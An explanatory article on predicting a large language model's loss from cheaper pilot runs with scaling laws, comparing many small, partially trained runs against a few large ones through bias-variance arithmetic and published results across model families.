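# Many small, partially trained runs or a few large ones: how to predict a large language model's performance from cheaper runs

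## Predicting a large model from smaller ones

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training one at full size is expensive, so developers first estimate how well it will perform. They do several cheaper training runs (pilot runs), fit a formula (a scaling law) to the results, and use it to predict the performance of the large model (the target model).

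Training a model can cost millions of dollars, according to MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically afford to train the largest models only once. A developer that chooses the wrong model size, or too little training text, discovers the mistake after spending the money.

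Experiments are also expensive. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of released models. Final training's share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The remaining spending covered synthetic data and basic research as well as pilot runs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that about 82% of the development cost of much smaller models also fell outside final training.

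### What a training run produces

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The smallest pilot models have a few million, and large models have hundreds of billions or more. The model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. During training, it processes the tokens in batches and assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

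Developers usually score a model by its loss on text kept out of training, and a lower loss is better. To compute the loss, they take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, reverse the sign, and average over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% (e⁻²) for the correct token.

Loss falls quickly at the start of a run and then more and more slowly, tracing what is called the loss curve. During the run, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its own loss, so one run supplies a series of measurements. But a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is not quite equivalent to the end of a short one, because developers usually shrink the optimizer's steps as the planned end approaches, and this learning-rate decay lowers the loss.

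Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The standard estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four operations more. That makes six per parameter per token, so with N parameters and D training tokens the compute is

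C ≈ 6ND

The estimate leaves out computation that grows with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn in *(Mis)Fitting*, their survey of 51 scaling-law papers, that the estimate may fail for models with very long contexts.

### The formula and its five constants

Most work on predicting loss uses an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised:

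L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would still have because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters. A sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for the number of training tokens.

Each pilot run has a known N and D and a measured loss. A fitting program then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to all the measured losses. In Li and colleagues' survey, the papers that reported how many data points they fitted used anywhere from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

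Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, published a careful set of constants. They recovered 240 data points from a chart in the 2022 paper and refitted the equation, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the terms come to:

- irreducible loss: 1.8172
- parameter term: 482.01 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815
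- token term: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752

The predicted loss is their sum, about 1.974. The same constants give about 2.530 for a pilot model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The two shrinking terms contribute 0.71 to the pilot's loss and 0.16 to the larger model's. E makes up the remaining 92% of the larger model's loss, but no pilot run measures it directly, so it has to be estimated from the way the losses level off.

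Because the exponents are small, loss falls slowly as parameters and tokens increase. Halving the parameter term takes 2^(1/α) times as many parameters, which is about 7.3 times as many with these constants. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) derives this rule for any power law. Halving the token term takes about 6.7 times as many tokens.

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published are a poor choice for these calculations. They rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the token term by about 13% when D is 10¹¹ tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues also showed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their own constants have standard errors of 0.03 on E and 0.02 on each exponent.

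Constants fitted to one set of models also can't safely be reused for another. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted the equation to many model families, which are sets of models that share an architecture and training data and differ only in size and number of training tokens. All five constants often differed dramatically between families. A developer with a new architecture or dataset therefore normally needs its own pilot runs.

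In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of language models follows power laws in parameters, data and compute, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's use of losses from unfinished runs. To test their advice they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model of the worked example. It used the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it on nearly every evaluation.

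### Why small runs are cheap

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and about 20 has since become the customary ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only in the sense that it gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, and that many developers deliberately go far above it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

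If D is always 20 times N, then C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 1-billion-parameter run takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a 10-billion-parameter run takes a hundred times as much, and Chinchilla took about 4,900 times as much.

By the same rule, small runs need very little compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculated that one run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 runs at 34 million, or 65,536 runs at 4 million. Their model sizes go up by doubling, so the 134-million model is one-eighth the size of the largest and takes one sixty-fourth as much compute. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

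Training compute grows with the square of model size only if the number of training tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whatever the ratio between them. If every model is trained on the same number of tokens, compute grows only in proportion to size, so small runs save much less. Compute is also proportional to the number of tokens processed, so stopping a run halfway through its tokens halves the compute it uses.

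### Scale-up factor and compute ratio

Two measures describe how far a prediction extrapolates, and they are easy to confuse. The scale-up factor is the target model's parameter count divided by that of the largest pilot model. The compute ratio is the target's training compute divided by that of the largest pilot run. When both models have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the compute ratio is the square of the scale-up factor. Otherwise, one measure can be large while the other is small.

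Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, provide a good example. They fitted a scaling law to five pilot runs, the largest with 0.411 billion parameters and 20 tokens for each, and used it to predict the loss of two much more expensive models. Applying C ≈ 6ND to their figures gives:

| | 1.4B-parameter target | 6.9B-parameter target |
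|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 900 billion | 138 billion |
| Training compute (FLOPs) | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Scale-up factor | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| Compute ratio | 373 | 282 |
| Target compute ÷ fitting budget | 315 | 238 |

The 6.9-billion-parameter model is a much larger extrapolation in size, but a smaller one in compute, because the smaller target was trained on so much more text. The last row uses a third measure, which divides by the whole fitting budget (the compute of all the pilot runs together, here 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs). Gadre and colleagues use this measure when they say their experiments took 300 times less compute than the targets. The largest pilot run alone accounts for about 84% of the fitting budget.

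The gap can be as wide in newer work. The largest model in Delphi, an open suite of models for scaling research, has 25 billion parameters and took 10²³ FLOPs to train. A smaller one, described in marin-community's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, has 6.7 billion parameters and took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The larger model therefore used 333 times the compute but has only 3.7 times the parameters. The smaller one was trained on about one token per parameter, far below the usual 20. A compute ratio such as "300×" doesn't show how much larger the target model is than the models used for the forecast.

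### One budget, two plans

Suppose a developer wants to predict the loss of an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and can use about 2% of that model's training compute for pilot runs. If one unit is the compute used by one run of a 134-million-parameter model, the developer has about 85 units.

One plan is to train three fairly large models, with 268 million, 537 million and 1.07 billion parameters. Training them takes 4, 16 and 64 units of compute, 84 in all. The scale-up factor is 8 and the compute ratio is 64.

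The other plan is to train sixteen models at each of four smaller sizes: 34, 67, 134 and 268 million parameters. These 64 runs use 85 units of compute, almost the same as the first plan. But the target is 32 times larger than the largest pilot model and takes 1,024 times its compute. The developer could also stop each run halfway and do twice as many runs with the same compute.

Each plan exposes the forecast mainly to a different kind of error. Two runs with the same N and D end at slightly different losses if they start from different random parameter values or read the data in a different order. The first plan can average out almost none of this variation. With the token ratio fixed, the scaling law reduces to a curve in compute with three constants, and three runs are only just enough to determine them, so an unusually high or low loss in any one run directly affects the prediction.

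If a developer repeated a whole plan a thousand times, with fresh random choices each time, the predictions would scatter around their average. This scatter is the variance, and adding pilot runs reduces it. The average might also differ from the target's true loss. That difference is the bias, and more runs at the same sizes would not remove it. Bias arises when the formula has slightly the wrong shape, or when small models differ from large ones in a way that the formula does not capture. It can be undetectable in the pilot runs and still matter a great deal at the target. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann equation predicted worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the test runs widened, as we would expect if the formula had slightly the wrong shape.

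The second plan should therefore be less affected by chance at each size, but it has a higher risk of bias. We can't tell which matters more just by comparing how much compute the plans use. Choshen and colleagues found that many small, partially trained models often predict better than a few large ones, but this depends on how noisy the runs are and how far the target model is from them in scale.

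They and many others score a forecast by its absolute relative error (ARE), the gap between predicted and actual loss divided by the actual loss. If the predicted loss is 2.05 and the trained model's loss is 1.97, the ARE is about 4%. A forecast that is too low gets the same ARE as one that is too high by the same amount. The ARE can also make an error look smaller than it is, because the actual loss in the denominator includes E. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, an ARE of 4% is about 0.08 in loss, or half of what a larger model and more data could still remove.

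## How bias and variance grow with the distance extrapolated

We can calculate both errors exactly if we replace the five-constant equation with a straight line. We plot each pilot run with x as the base-10 logarithm of its training compute and y as the natural logarithm of its loss. If loss were a pure power law in compute, the points would fall on a straight line, apart from noise. One unit of x is a factor of ten in compute (a decade), and a difference of 0.01 in y is about 1% of the loss.

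The forecast is the height of the fitted line at x\*, the target's position on the horizontal axis. Real scaling laws are slightly curved on this plot, which becomes important later. But a straight line shows where each error comes from and keeps the arithmetic short.

### The variance of a straight-line forecast

Suppose first that the line is the right shape. Each pilot run then has

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + εᵢ

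where εᵢ is chance variation with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Assume also that σ is the same for every run and that one run's error has no bearing on another's. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Method of Least Squares for Simple Linear Regression* (2015) derives the variance of the forecast from these assumptions.

Least squares picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical gaps to the points. This line always passes through the average point (x̄, ȳ). If S stands for Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², its slope is

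b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / S

and its height at the target is ȳ + b(x\* − x̄). Substituting the slope turns the forecast into a weighted sum of the measured log losses, in which run i has the weight

hᵢ = 1/n + (x\* − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)/S

Lourie and colleagues use these weights, known as leverages, to work out how far an error in one measurement moves a scaling-law forecast. If the log loss of run i is too high by ε, the forecast moves by hᵢε, where hᵢ is that run's weight. With four equally spaced sizes and a target one step above the largest, the weights from smallest to largest are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With the target seven steps above the largest, they become −2.3, −0.6, 1.1 and 2.8. They still add up to 1, but an error of 1% at the largest size moves the forecast by 2.8%.

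Because the errors are independent, the variance of the forecast is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. The deviations xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel and we get

variance = σ² [1/n + (x\* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

The 1/n term is the uncertainty in the line's height at the centre of the data, where the height is the average of n measurements. The other term is the uncertainty in the slope, multiplied by the distance to the target from the average pilot run, not the largest one. Adding very small runs therefore moves the centre of the data away from the target.

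The denominator, S, measures how widely the pilot runs are spread. When the runs are nearly the same size, small errors in their results change the fitted slope a lot. Doubling every deviation from x̄ makes S four times as large and halves the slope's standard error. Repeating the whole set of runs also helps, because S is a sum over runs. Running the same design four times divides both terms by four and halves the standard deviation.

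Once the target is far from the data, the 1/n term hardly matters and the standard deviation grows in proportion to distance. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction* gives the example of a line relating skin cancer deaths to latitude in 49 American states. The average latitude is 39.5 degrees. The line's standard error is 2.75 deaths per 10 million people at 40 degrees and 7.42 at 28 degrees.

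The same course restricts the formula to values of x within the range of the data. A developer predicting a large model's performance from small models always goes outside that range. The formula still gives the correct variance if the straight line holds all the way to the target, but the pilot runs can't establish that it does.

### What the line misses

In *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, Box and Draper (1959) argued that experimenters should assume their formula is always somewhat wrong and plan for bias as well as variance. In their first worked example, they fitted a straight line to a quadratic relationship, and the same example suits this section.

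Let the true curve be β₀ + β₁x + cx². If c is positive, log loss flattens as compute grows, so a straight line fitted to small runs predicts too low a loss for the target.

To find out how much too low, write d for a run's deviation xᵢ − x̄ and D for the target's distance x\* − x̄. Measured from the centre of the data, x² equals x̄² + 2x̄d + d². The first two parts are a constant and a straight line, which the fit reproduces perfectly, so only the d² part causes trouble. The best straight line through the values of d² has height Σd²/n at the centre and slope Σd³/Σd². At the target the true value is D², and the forecast falls short by

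bias = c [D² − D × Σd³/Σd² − Σd²/n]

If the pilot sizes are symmetric about their average, Σd³ is zero and the middle term drops out. The last term is small when the target is well outside the data. The bias is then roughly cD², so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the bias but only doubles the standard deviation. Repeating the whole set of runs does not change the bias, because the numerator and denominator of each fraction in the formula grow by the same factor.

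### Two designs at 1% of the target's compute

Suppose a developer can spend about 1% of the target's training compute on pilot runs. With x measured relative to the target, x\* = 0 and a run with 1% of the target's compute is at x = −2.

Design A has three runs, at 0.6%, 0.3% and 0.1% of the target's compute, so their positions are −2.222, −2.523 and −3. Design B has 80 runs, 20 at each of the positions −5, −4.5, −4 and −3.5, which range from 0.001% to about 0.03% of the target's compute. If the target is the 8.6-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, and every model has 20 training tokens per parameter, A's models have about 270 to 670 million parameters and B's have 27 to 153 million.

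| Step | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs, n | 3 | 80 |
| Total compute, share of target | 1.00% | 0.92% |
| Average position, x̄ | −2.582 | −4.25 |
| Distance to target, D | 2.582 | 4.25 |
| Σd² | 0.308 | 25 |
| 1/n | 0.333 | 0.0125 |
| D²/Σd² | 21.64 | 0.7225 |
| Variance | 21.98σ² | 0.735σ² |
| Standard deviation | 4.69σ | 0.86σ |
| Σd³ | −0.0265 | 0 |
| Bias | 6.78c | 17.75c |

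For B, the sum of squares is 20 × (0.75² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.75²) = 25, and the bias is (4.25² − 25/80)c = 17.75c. For A, the bias is (6.665 + 0.222 − 0.103)c = 6.78c.

A's forecast is more than five times as noisy as B's, even though A's runs are much closer to the target. A's leverages are 3.35 for the largest run, 0.83 for the middle one and −3.17 for the smallest, and each applies to a single run, so the noise isn't averaged out. B's leverages are similar in magnitude, from 2.8 for the largest of its four sizes to −2.3 for the smallest, but each applies to the mean of 20 runs.

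To compare the designs overall, add the variance to the square of the bias, which gives the average squared error:

- A: 21.98σ² + 46.0c²
- B: 0.735σ² + 315.1c²

A and B are equally accurate when 21.24σ² = 269.0c², which gives c ≈ 0.281σ. B is more accurate below that value, and A is more accurate above it. With c at 0.1σ, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 4.7σ for A and 2.0σ for B. With c at 0.5σ, it is 5.8σ for A and 8.9σ for B.

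A developer won't know c in advance, or perhaps even its sign. Draper and Guttman (1992), in *Treating Bias as Variance for Experimental Design Purposes*, proposed treating the coefficients of the missing terms as random numbers centred on zero. The arithmetic above still holds if c² is replaced by the average squared curvature the developer expects. The developer can therefore use the break-even value for planning, and choose B if the typical size of the curvature is less than about 0.28σ per decade squared.

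### Changing one thing at a time

The break-even depends on the particular designs, so it's worth checking which features it is sensitive to.

| Case | A: standard deviation | A: bias | B: standard deviation | B: bias | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.69σ | 6.78c | 0.86σ | 17.75c | 0.281σ |
| Target 10 times nearer | 2.91σ | 2.53c | 0.66σ | 10.25c | 0.285σ |
| Target 10 times further | 6.48σ | 13.03c | 1.06σ | 27.25c | 0.267σ |
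| 10 times the budget: A moves up, B adds copies | 2.91σ | 2.53c | 0.27σ | 17.75c | 0.165σ |

Changing the target's compute by a factor of ten in either direction, with the same pilot runs, hardly moves the break-even. Bias grows faster than noise with distance, and B is the more biased design, but A's noise also grows quickly because its three runs are so close together. Over this range the two effects nearly offset each other. Much further out, the break-even would slowly fall. Extrapolating further makes both forecasts worse, but it has little effect on which of these two designs to choose.

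The last row describes a developer with ten times the compute budget. Design A uses ten times as much compute for each of its three runs, which brings them to 6%, 3% and 1% of the target's compute. Design B keeps the old run sizes and increases the number of runs from 80 to 800. B's standard deviation drops to 0.27σ, but its bias stays at 17.75c, and the break-even falls to 0.165σ. Even an unlimited number of runs at those sizes would raise the break-even only to 0.166σ.

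If B's developer had also moved to runs ten times larger and kept the number at 80, the break-even would have been 0.285σ, by the same arithmetic as for a target ten times nearer. The fall to 0.165σ is therefore entirely the result of adding copies instead of training larger models. Each extra copy reduces B's error by less than the one before, and by 80 runs chance is already a minor part of that error unless c is very small.

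Most of design A's noise comes from its runs spanning less than a factor of ten in compute. If the developer spreads the same three runs out to 0.9%, 0.09% and 0.009% of the target's compute, the total is still 1%, but Σd² rises from 0.308 to 2 and the standard deviation falls from 4.69σ to 2.23σ. The bias rises only from 6.78c to 8.61c. B is better than this wider version of A only if c is below 0.133σ, so a good part of B's apparent advantage came from its wider range of sizes and not from its 80 runs.

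Box and Draper faced a similar choice of how widely to spread the runs. They wanted to fit a straight line that was accurate on average over a region scaled to run from −1 to 1, and they measured spread as the root-mean-square distance of the runs from the centre. The runs should be as far apart as possible if only variance matters, but the best spread is 0.58 if only bias matters. It rises only to 0.62 when the two contribute equally, and to 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. They concluded that an experimenter who had to ignore one of the two might do better to ignore variance.

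Their numbers don't transfer to scaling laws, because they could run experiments in the middle of the region they cared about, whereas a developer can't train pilot models on both sides of the target. The developer can reduce bias by moving the runs towards the target, but reducing variance requires spreading them out, which in practice means adding small runs and so moving the average run further from the target. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, make this kind of choice with an algorithm that picks each new run by how much it should reduce uncertainty at the target.

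### Whether the pilot runs can reveal the curvature

Running design B first and adding larger runs only if the results show curvature would be unreliable in this example, because the check for curvature is too weak. Box and Draper thought that a good design should allow such a check.

B's own 80 runs would usually be too noisy to reveal curvature large enough to make B the worse design. Subtracting the best straight-line fit from x² at B's four sizes leaves 0.25 at the two outer sizes and −0.25 at the two inner ones. The squares of these residuals sum to 5 over the 80 runs, so the standard error of an estimate of c is σ/√5, or about 0.45σ, while c at the break-even is only 0.28σ. With 800 runs the standard error falls to 0.14σ, but the break-even also falls, to 0.165σ, so checking for curvature this way is still unreliable.

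The developer could fit a quadratic to B's runs and estimate c from them. That removes the bias if the true curve is quadratic, but any error in c is multiplied by 17.75 at the target. The standard deviation of the forecast rises from 0.86σ to 8.0σ, well above A's 4.69σ. Repeating runs is much more useful here. With 800 runs, the quadratic forecast has a standard deviation of 2.5σ, slightly below the 2.9σ of the straight-line forecast from A's larger runs. Whether small runs are worth repeating therefore depends on the formula as well as the budget, and a formula flexible enough to follow the true curve needs a lot of data to fit accurately.

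A developer who fully trusted the straight line could cut the variance further by dropping the middle sizes. Putting 28 runs at each end of B's range uses the same compute and gives a standard deviation of 0.77σ. But a straight line can always pass through the average results at two sizes, so these 56 runs would give no information about curvature.

### Where real scaling laws differ

The largest departure from the model is irreducible loss, because a law that levels off at a floor curves on a log-log plot. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues published, the loss of the 8.6-billion-parameter target should be 2.15. A straight line through noise-free losses at A's three sizes predicts 1.92. One through B's four sizes predicts 1.53, which is impossible because it is below the irreducible loss of 1.82. For B to beat A under these conditions, σ would have to be about 0.07, meaning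 that otherwise identical runs typically differed by around 7% in loss.

A plain log-log line is therefore a poor way to forecast a language model's loss. If developers knew E, they could subtract it from every loss and plot the logarithm of the remainder. With these constants, that plot is almost straight because, as compute grows, the parameter term and the token term shrink at nearly the same rate. Lourie and colleagues point out that, with E known, the problem would essentially be the linear regression above.

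But E is unknown, and estimating it brings back a good deal of variance. If we fit a curve with three constants (E, a multiplier and one exponent) to each design and assume that the noise is small, the standard deviation of the forecast becomes about 4.8σ for B and 39σ for A. A's is so much larger because A has only as many runs as constants. If σ were 0.2%, the standard deviation would be about 1% of the loss for B and 8% for A.

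This shifts the comparison considerably in B's favour. The formula now allows for the main source of curvature, so bias should be smaller, while the penalty for few runs is much greater. A developer with only three pilot runs would have to take E or the exponent from another source, and constants from one model family are often wrong for another. B could still be the worse choice if small models departed from the fitted curve in some other way, but its extra bias would have to be very large compared with σ.

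Experiments show the same sensitivity to E. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to separate random samples, each of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it, because the estimates of irreducible loss varied greatly from sample to sample. The same problem arose when they compared two ways of placing normalization layers, the parts of a network that keep its internal values in a stable range. One arrangement, called pre-norm, had the lower loss over the sizes they tested. The other was forecast to overtake it at larger scales when each arrangement had its own irreducible loss, but not when both shared a single value.

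The model also assumes that σ is the same at every size. If small runs are noisier, B loses some of its advantage, but under the straight-line model its forecast has the larger standard deviation only if its runs are more than 5.5 times as noisy as A's. A developer has to measure σ and how it changes with scale.

Errors that the runs share are more dangerous than independent ones, because the variance formula doesn't account for them and averaging doesn't remove them. They behave like bias even when the fitted formula has exactly the right shape. Suppose the developer trains all 20 of B's largest models with the same badly chosen learning rate, and every loss comes out 1% too high. The straight-line forecast is then 2.8% too high. The same mistake at the smallest size makes the forecast 2.3% too low, because the line becomes steeper.

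Finally, the target run has noise of its own. The variance formula describes the uncertainty in the target model's average loss over many repetitions, but the developer will train it only once. Carnegie Mellon University's *Predictive Inference for the Simple Linear Model* (2015) shows that predicting a single new result adds another σ² to the variance. For the straight-line forecasts, that raises A's standard deviation from 4.69σ to 4.79σ and B's from 0.86σ to 1.32σ. The break-even between the designs doesn't change, because both variances grow by the same amount. Even a perfect scaling law, fitted to an unlimited number of pilot runs, would typically miss the loss of a single target run by about σ.

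## What the largest comparison found

Whether many small runs predict better than a few large ones depends on how noisy real training runs are and how closely their losses follow the fitted curve. Choshen and colleagues investigated this with models that other groups had already trained. In each set of models, they predicted the largest model's loss from different selections of the smaller ones and compared the predictions with its actual loss.

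### The models and the method

Choshen and colleagues collected data on 485 pretrained models from more than 40 families. The dataset contains measurements of loss or perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 1.9 million training steps. They focused on families whose largest model has more than 3 billion parameters. Some of the data were public, and some came through private correspondence. Where developers had published a chart but not the models, they read the values off the chart.

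Four model families matter most for the results: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, Meta's OPT, and Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI built to study how language models train. Most models in the dataset are transformers, the standard architecture for language models, but a few use other designs.

The researchers fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws, all with the five-constant equation that Hoffmann and colleagues popularised. They counted every checkpoint as a separate data point, with N as the model's size and D as the number of tokens processed so far. They knew that learning-rate decay can make a checkpoint differ from the final model of a shorter run, but they treated the two alike and tested whether the predictions were still accurate.

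For each law, a least-squares routine found the constants that minimized the total squared gap between fitted and measured losses. A second fitting program gave similar results when it converged, but it was slow and often failed to do so. Repeating the analysis with Huber loss, an error measure that gives less weight to outliers, produced the same trends.

They left out families with fewer than three models. In every other family, they held out all the models of the largest size and fitted the law to smaller ones. To score a law, they averaged its ARE over several checkpoints of the held-out model. They describe these as a few checkpoints near the end of training, although their formal definition includes every checkpoint after the first 30% of the training tokens. Averaging smooths out brief jumps in the held-out model's loss, but it can't remove the effect of that model's random seed, because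 the checkpoints all come from the same run.

As a baseline, they also predicted that the target would do no better than the best pilot model. That forecast was off by 18% on average across the families, so some extrapolation is worthwhile.

### Trading size against number and length of training

The central result is a grid of prediction errors for several model families, with three dimensions: the share of the training tokens that the pilot models had processed, the number of pilot models, and the scale-up factor from the largest pilot model to the target, which is the largest model in the family. Each cell represents one fitted law, and its colour shows the error in predicting the target's performance. Choshen and colleagues plotted two dimensions at a time. For example, in the panels that vary the scale-up factor and the share of tokens, every law uses four pilot models.

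Lines across the panels join cells whose pilot runs need the same total compute. Moving along one of these equal-compute contours shows what a developer could have bought with the same money. GPT-3 makes a convenient example, because OpenAI trained all eight sizes on 300 billion tokens. The compute for a set of GPT-3 runs is therefore proportional to the sum of their parameter counts, multiplied by the share of the tokens they process. Three quite different sets cost almost the same:

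| Pilot runs | Share of tokens | Compute, share of target | Scale-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four smallest models, 0.125B to 1.3B | 100% | 1.4% | 134 |
| Four larger models, 1.3B to 13B | 10% | 1.4% | 13 |
| All seven models below the target | 10% | 1.4% | 13 |

Going from the second set to the third adds three models and raises the compute by only about 5%, so in a family like this, a developer hardly has to choose between more models and larger ones. The main tradeoff in compute is between training small models fully and training larger ones for a short time.

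Choshen and colleagues concluded in the caption to the grid that, because of noise, it is "often preferable" to extrapolate from many small, partially trained models than from a few large ones. They were more cautious in the abstract, where they wrote that training several small models is "sometimes more useful" than training a single large one. That claim is also weaker because it compares the small models with only one large model rather than a few.

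Here, "many" models means eight or more. The grid puts all such fits in a single row because these families don't come in many sizes, so its range is much narrower than the 3 to 80 runs compared in the worked example above.

The researchers also marked the cheapest cells that achieved an ARE of 15%, 10% and 5%. These markers make cheap designs look more reliable than they are, because the researchers chose the cells after seeing all the errors. Suppose ten cheap designs each give a forecast whose error is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10%. Each has a 38% chance of coming within 5% of the right answer. If their errors were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one did. The real chance is lower because cells in the grid share many of the same runs, but a developer still can't know in advance which cheap design will be accurate.

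### Results by family

In GPT-3, Gopher and OPT, the four smallest models were enough to predict the largest with an error under 10%. But the size gap between those four and the largest differs greatly by family. In GPT-3, the four smallest go up to 1.3 billion parameters and the largest has 175 billion. The OPT models in the dataset have 0.12, 1.3, 6.7, 13, 30 and 175 billion parameters, so the four smallest already reach 13 billion, and the largest is only about 13 times that size.

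The GPT-3 forecast is the more impressive one, but it's easier than you might expect from a scale-up factor of 134. Every size processed the same number of tokens, so the compute ratio is also 134. The ratio would have been about 18,000 if OpenAI had used 20 tokens per parameter throughout. The token term B/D^β is also the same for a fully trained pilot model as for the target, so only the parameter term has to be extrapolated.

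An error under 10% is also a fairly loose standard for loss. Irreducible loss makes up about 92% of Chinchilla's predicted loss, so predicting that Chinchilla would reach the irreducible loss would be wrong by only about 8%.

Choshen and colleagues also tried predicting from a single model. One size isn't enough to estimate how loss changes with size, so they took A and α from earlier work on other models and fitted the remaining constants to the single model's checkpoints. The table compares some of these results with the forecasts from four models.

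| Family | Pilot models | Target | Scale-up factor | ARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | four, up to 1.3B | 175B | 134 | under 10% |
| OPT | four, up to 13B | 175B | 13 | under 10% |
| OPT | one, 13B | 175B | 13 | 25% |
| OPT | one, 30B | 175B | 6 | 15% |
| OLMo | one, 1B | 7B | 7 | under 1% |

The OPT results are some of the clearest evidence for using several models. Predicting from the 13-billion-parameter model alone gave an error of 25%, and adding the three smaller models brought it below 10%. Using the 30-billion-parameter model alone gave an error of 15%. If every model processed the same number of tokens, adding the three smaller models would have increased the compute by about 62%, compared with 131% for switching to the 30-billion-parameter model. Averaging out noise is probably only part of the reason for the improvement. With four sizes, the researchers could also estimate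 how OPT itself scales instead of relying on how other models scale.

Borrowing worked very well for OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, with an error under 1%. Luck may have helped, since Choshen and colleagues regard an error of roughly 4% as the best a scaling law can usually achieve. Borrowing did not work for T5-Pile, whose models use an encoder to read the input and a separate decoder to write the output.

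Borrowing works partly because the five constants don't vary independently. Three combinations of them account for 99.49% of their variation across families. A and α tend to rise together, as do B and β. Some of this correlation probably comes from the fitting. The term A/N^α has to match the losses of models with hundreds of millions or billions of parameters, so a law with a larger α needs a larger A to pass through the same points. Two families can therefore have very different constants and still have similar losses at the sizes developers train.

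Percentage errors from different model families are not always comparable, because the dataset mixes losses with perplexities. The plotted predictions for the largest OPT model are around 10. A loss of 10 would be barely better than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so the values are almost certainly perplexities. At a perplexity of 10, a 10% error corresponds to an error of about 4% in loss. OPT's errors would therefore look too large next to GPT-3's, but comparisons within OPT would still hold.

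### Pythia and the problem of odd runs

Pythia gave the most mixed results. Its smallest models did not predict the largest one well, and adding more small models doesn't help if they predict the target poorly. The other sizes all gave similar fits. Choshen and colleagues still considered the forecast reliable when the target was 34 times the size of the largest pilot model (12 billion parameters, compared with about 0.35 billion).

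Adding a larger pilot model could also make the forecast worse. This happened with Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model, even though including it brought the pilot runs closer in size to the target. One group of Pythia models also made the fits worse, even after the researchers added a larger model. The effect shrank once the fit included enough models, and it disappeared when the researchers replaced the largest model in the group.

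This may be because the largest pilot model has the most leverage on the forecast, as in the straight-line example, so an unusual loss there does the most harm. When a developer adds still larger models, that model is no longer at the end of the range and has less influence.

Choshen and colleagues attributed the problem to greater variance among large models, but a single 2.8-billion-parameter run isn't enough to establish that. The run may have had an unlucky random seed, or models of that size may have been badly configured, and finding out which would require repeated runs.

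The researchers hoped to detect odd models without knowing the target's loss, so they tried cross-validation. They left out each pilot size in turn, fitted the scaling law to the others and checked how well it predicted the one left out. They reasoned that a badly predicted model was probably the odd one, and that removing it should improve the final forecast.

In 58% of cases, the final forecast was worse without the hardest-to-predict model than without any other model. Choshen and colleagues concluded that predictions usually failed because the remaining models were poor predictors, not because anything was wrong with the missing model.

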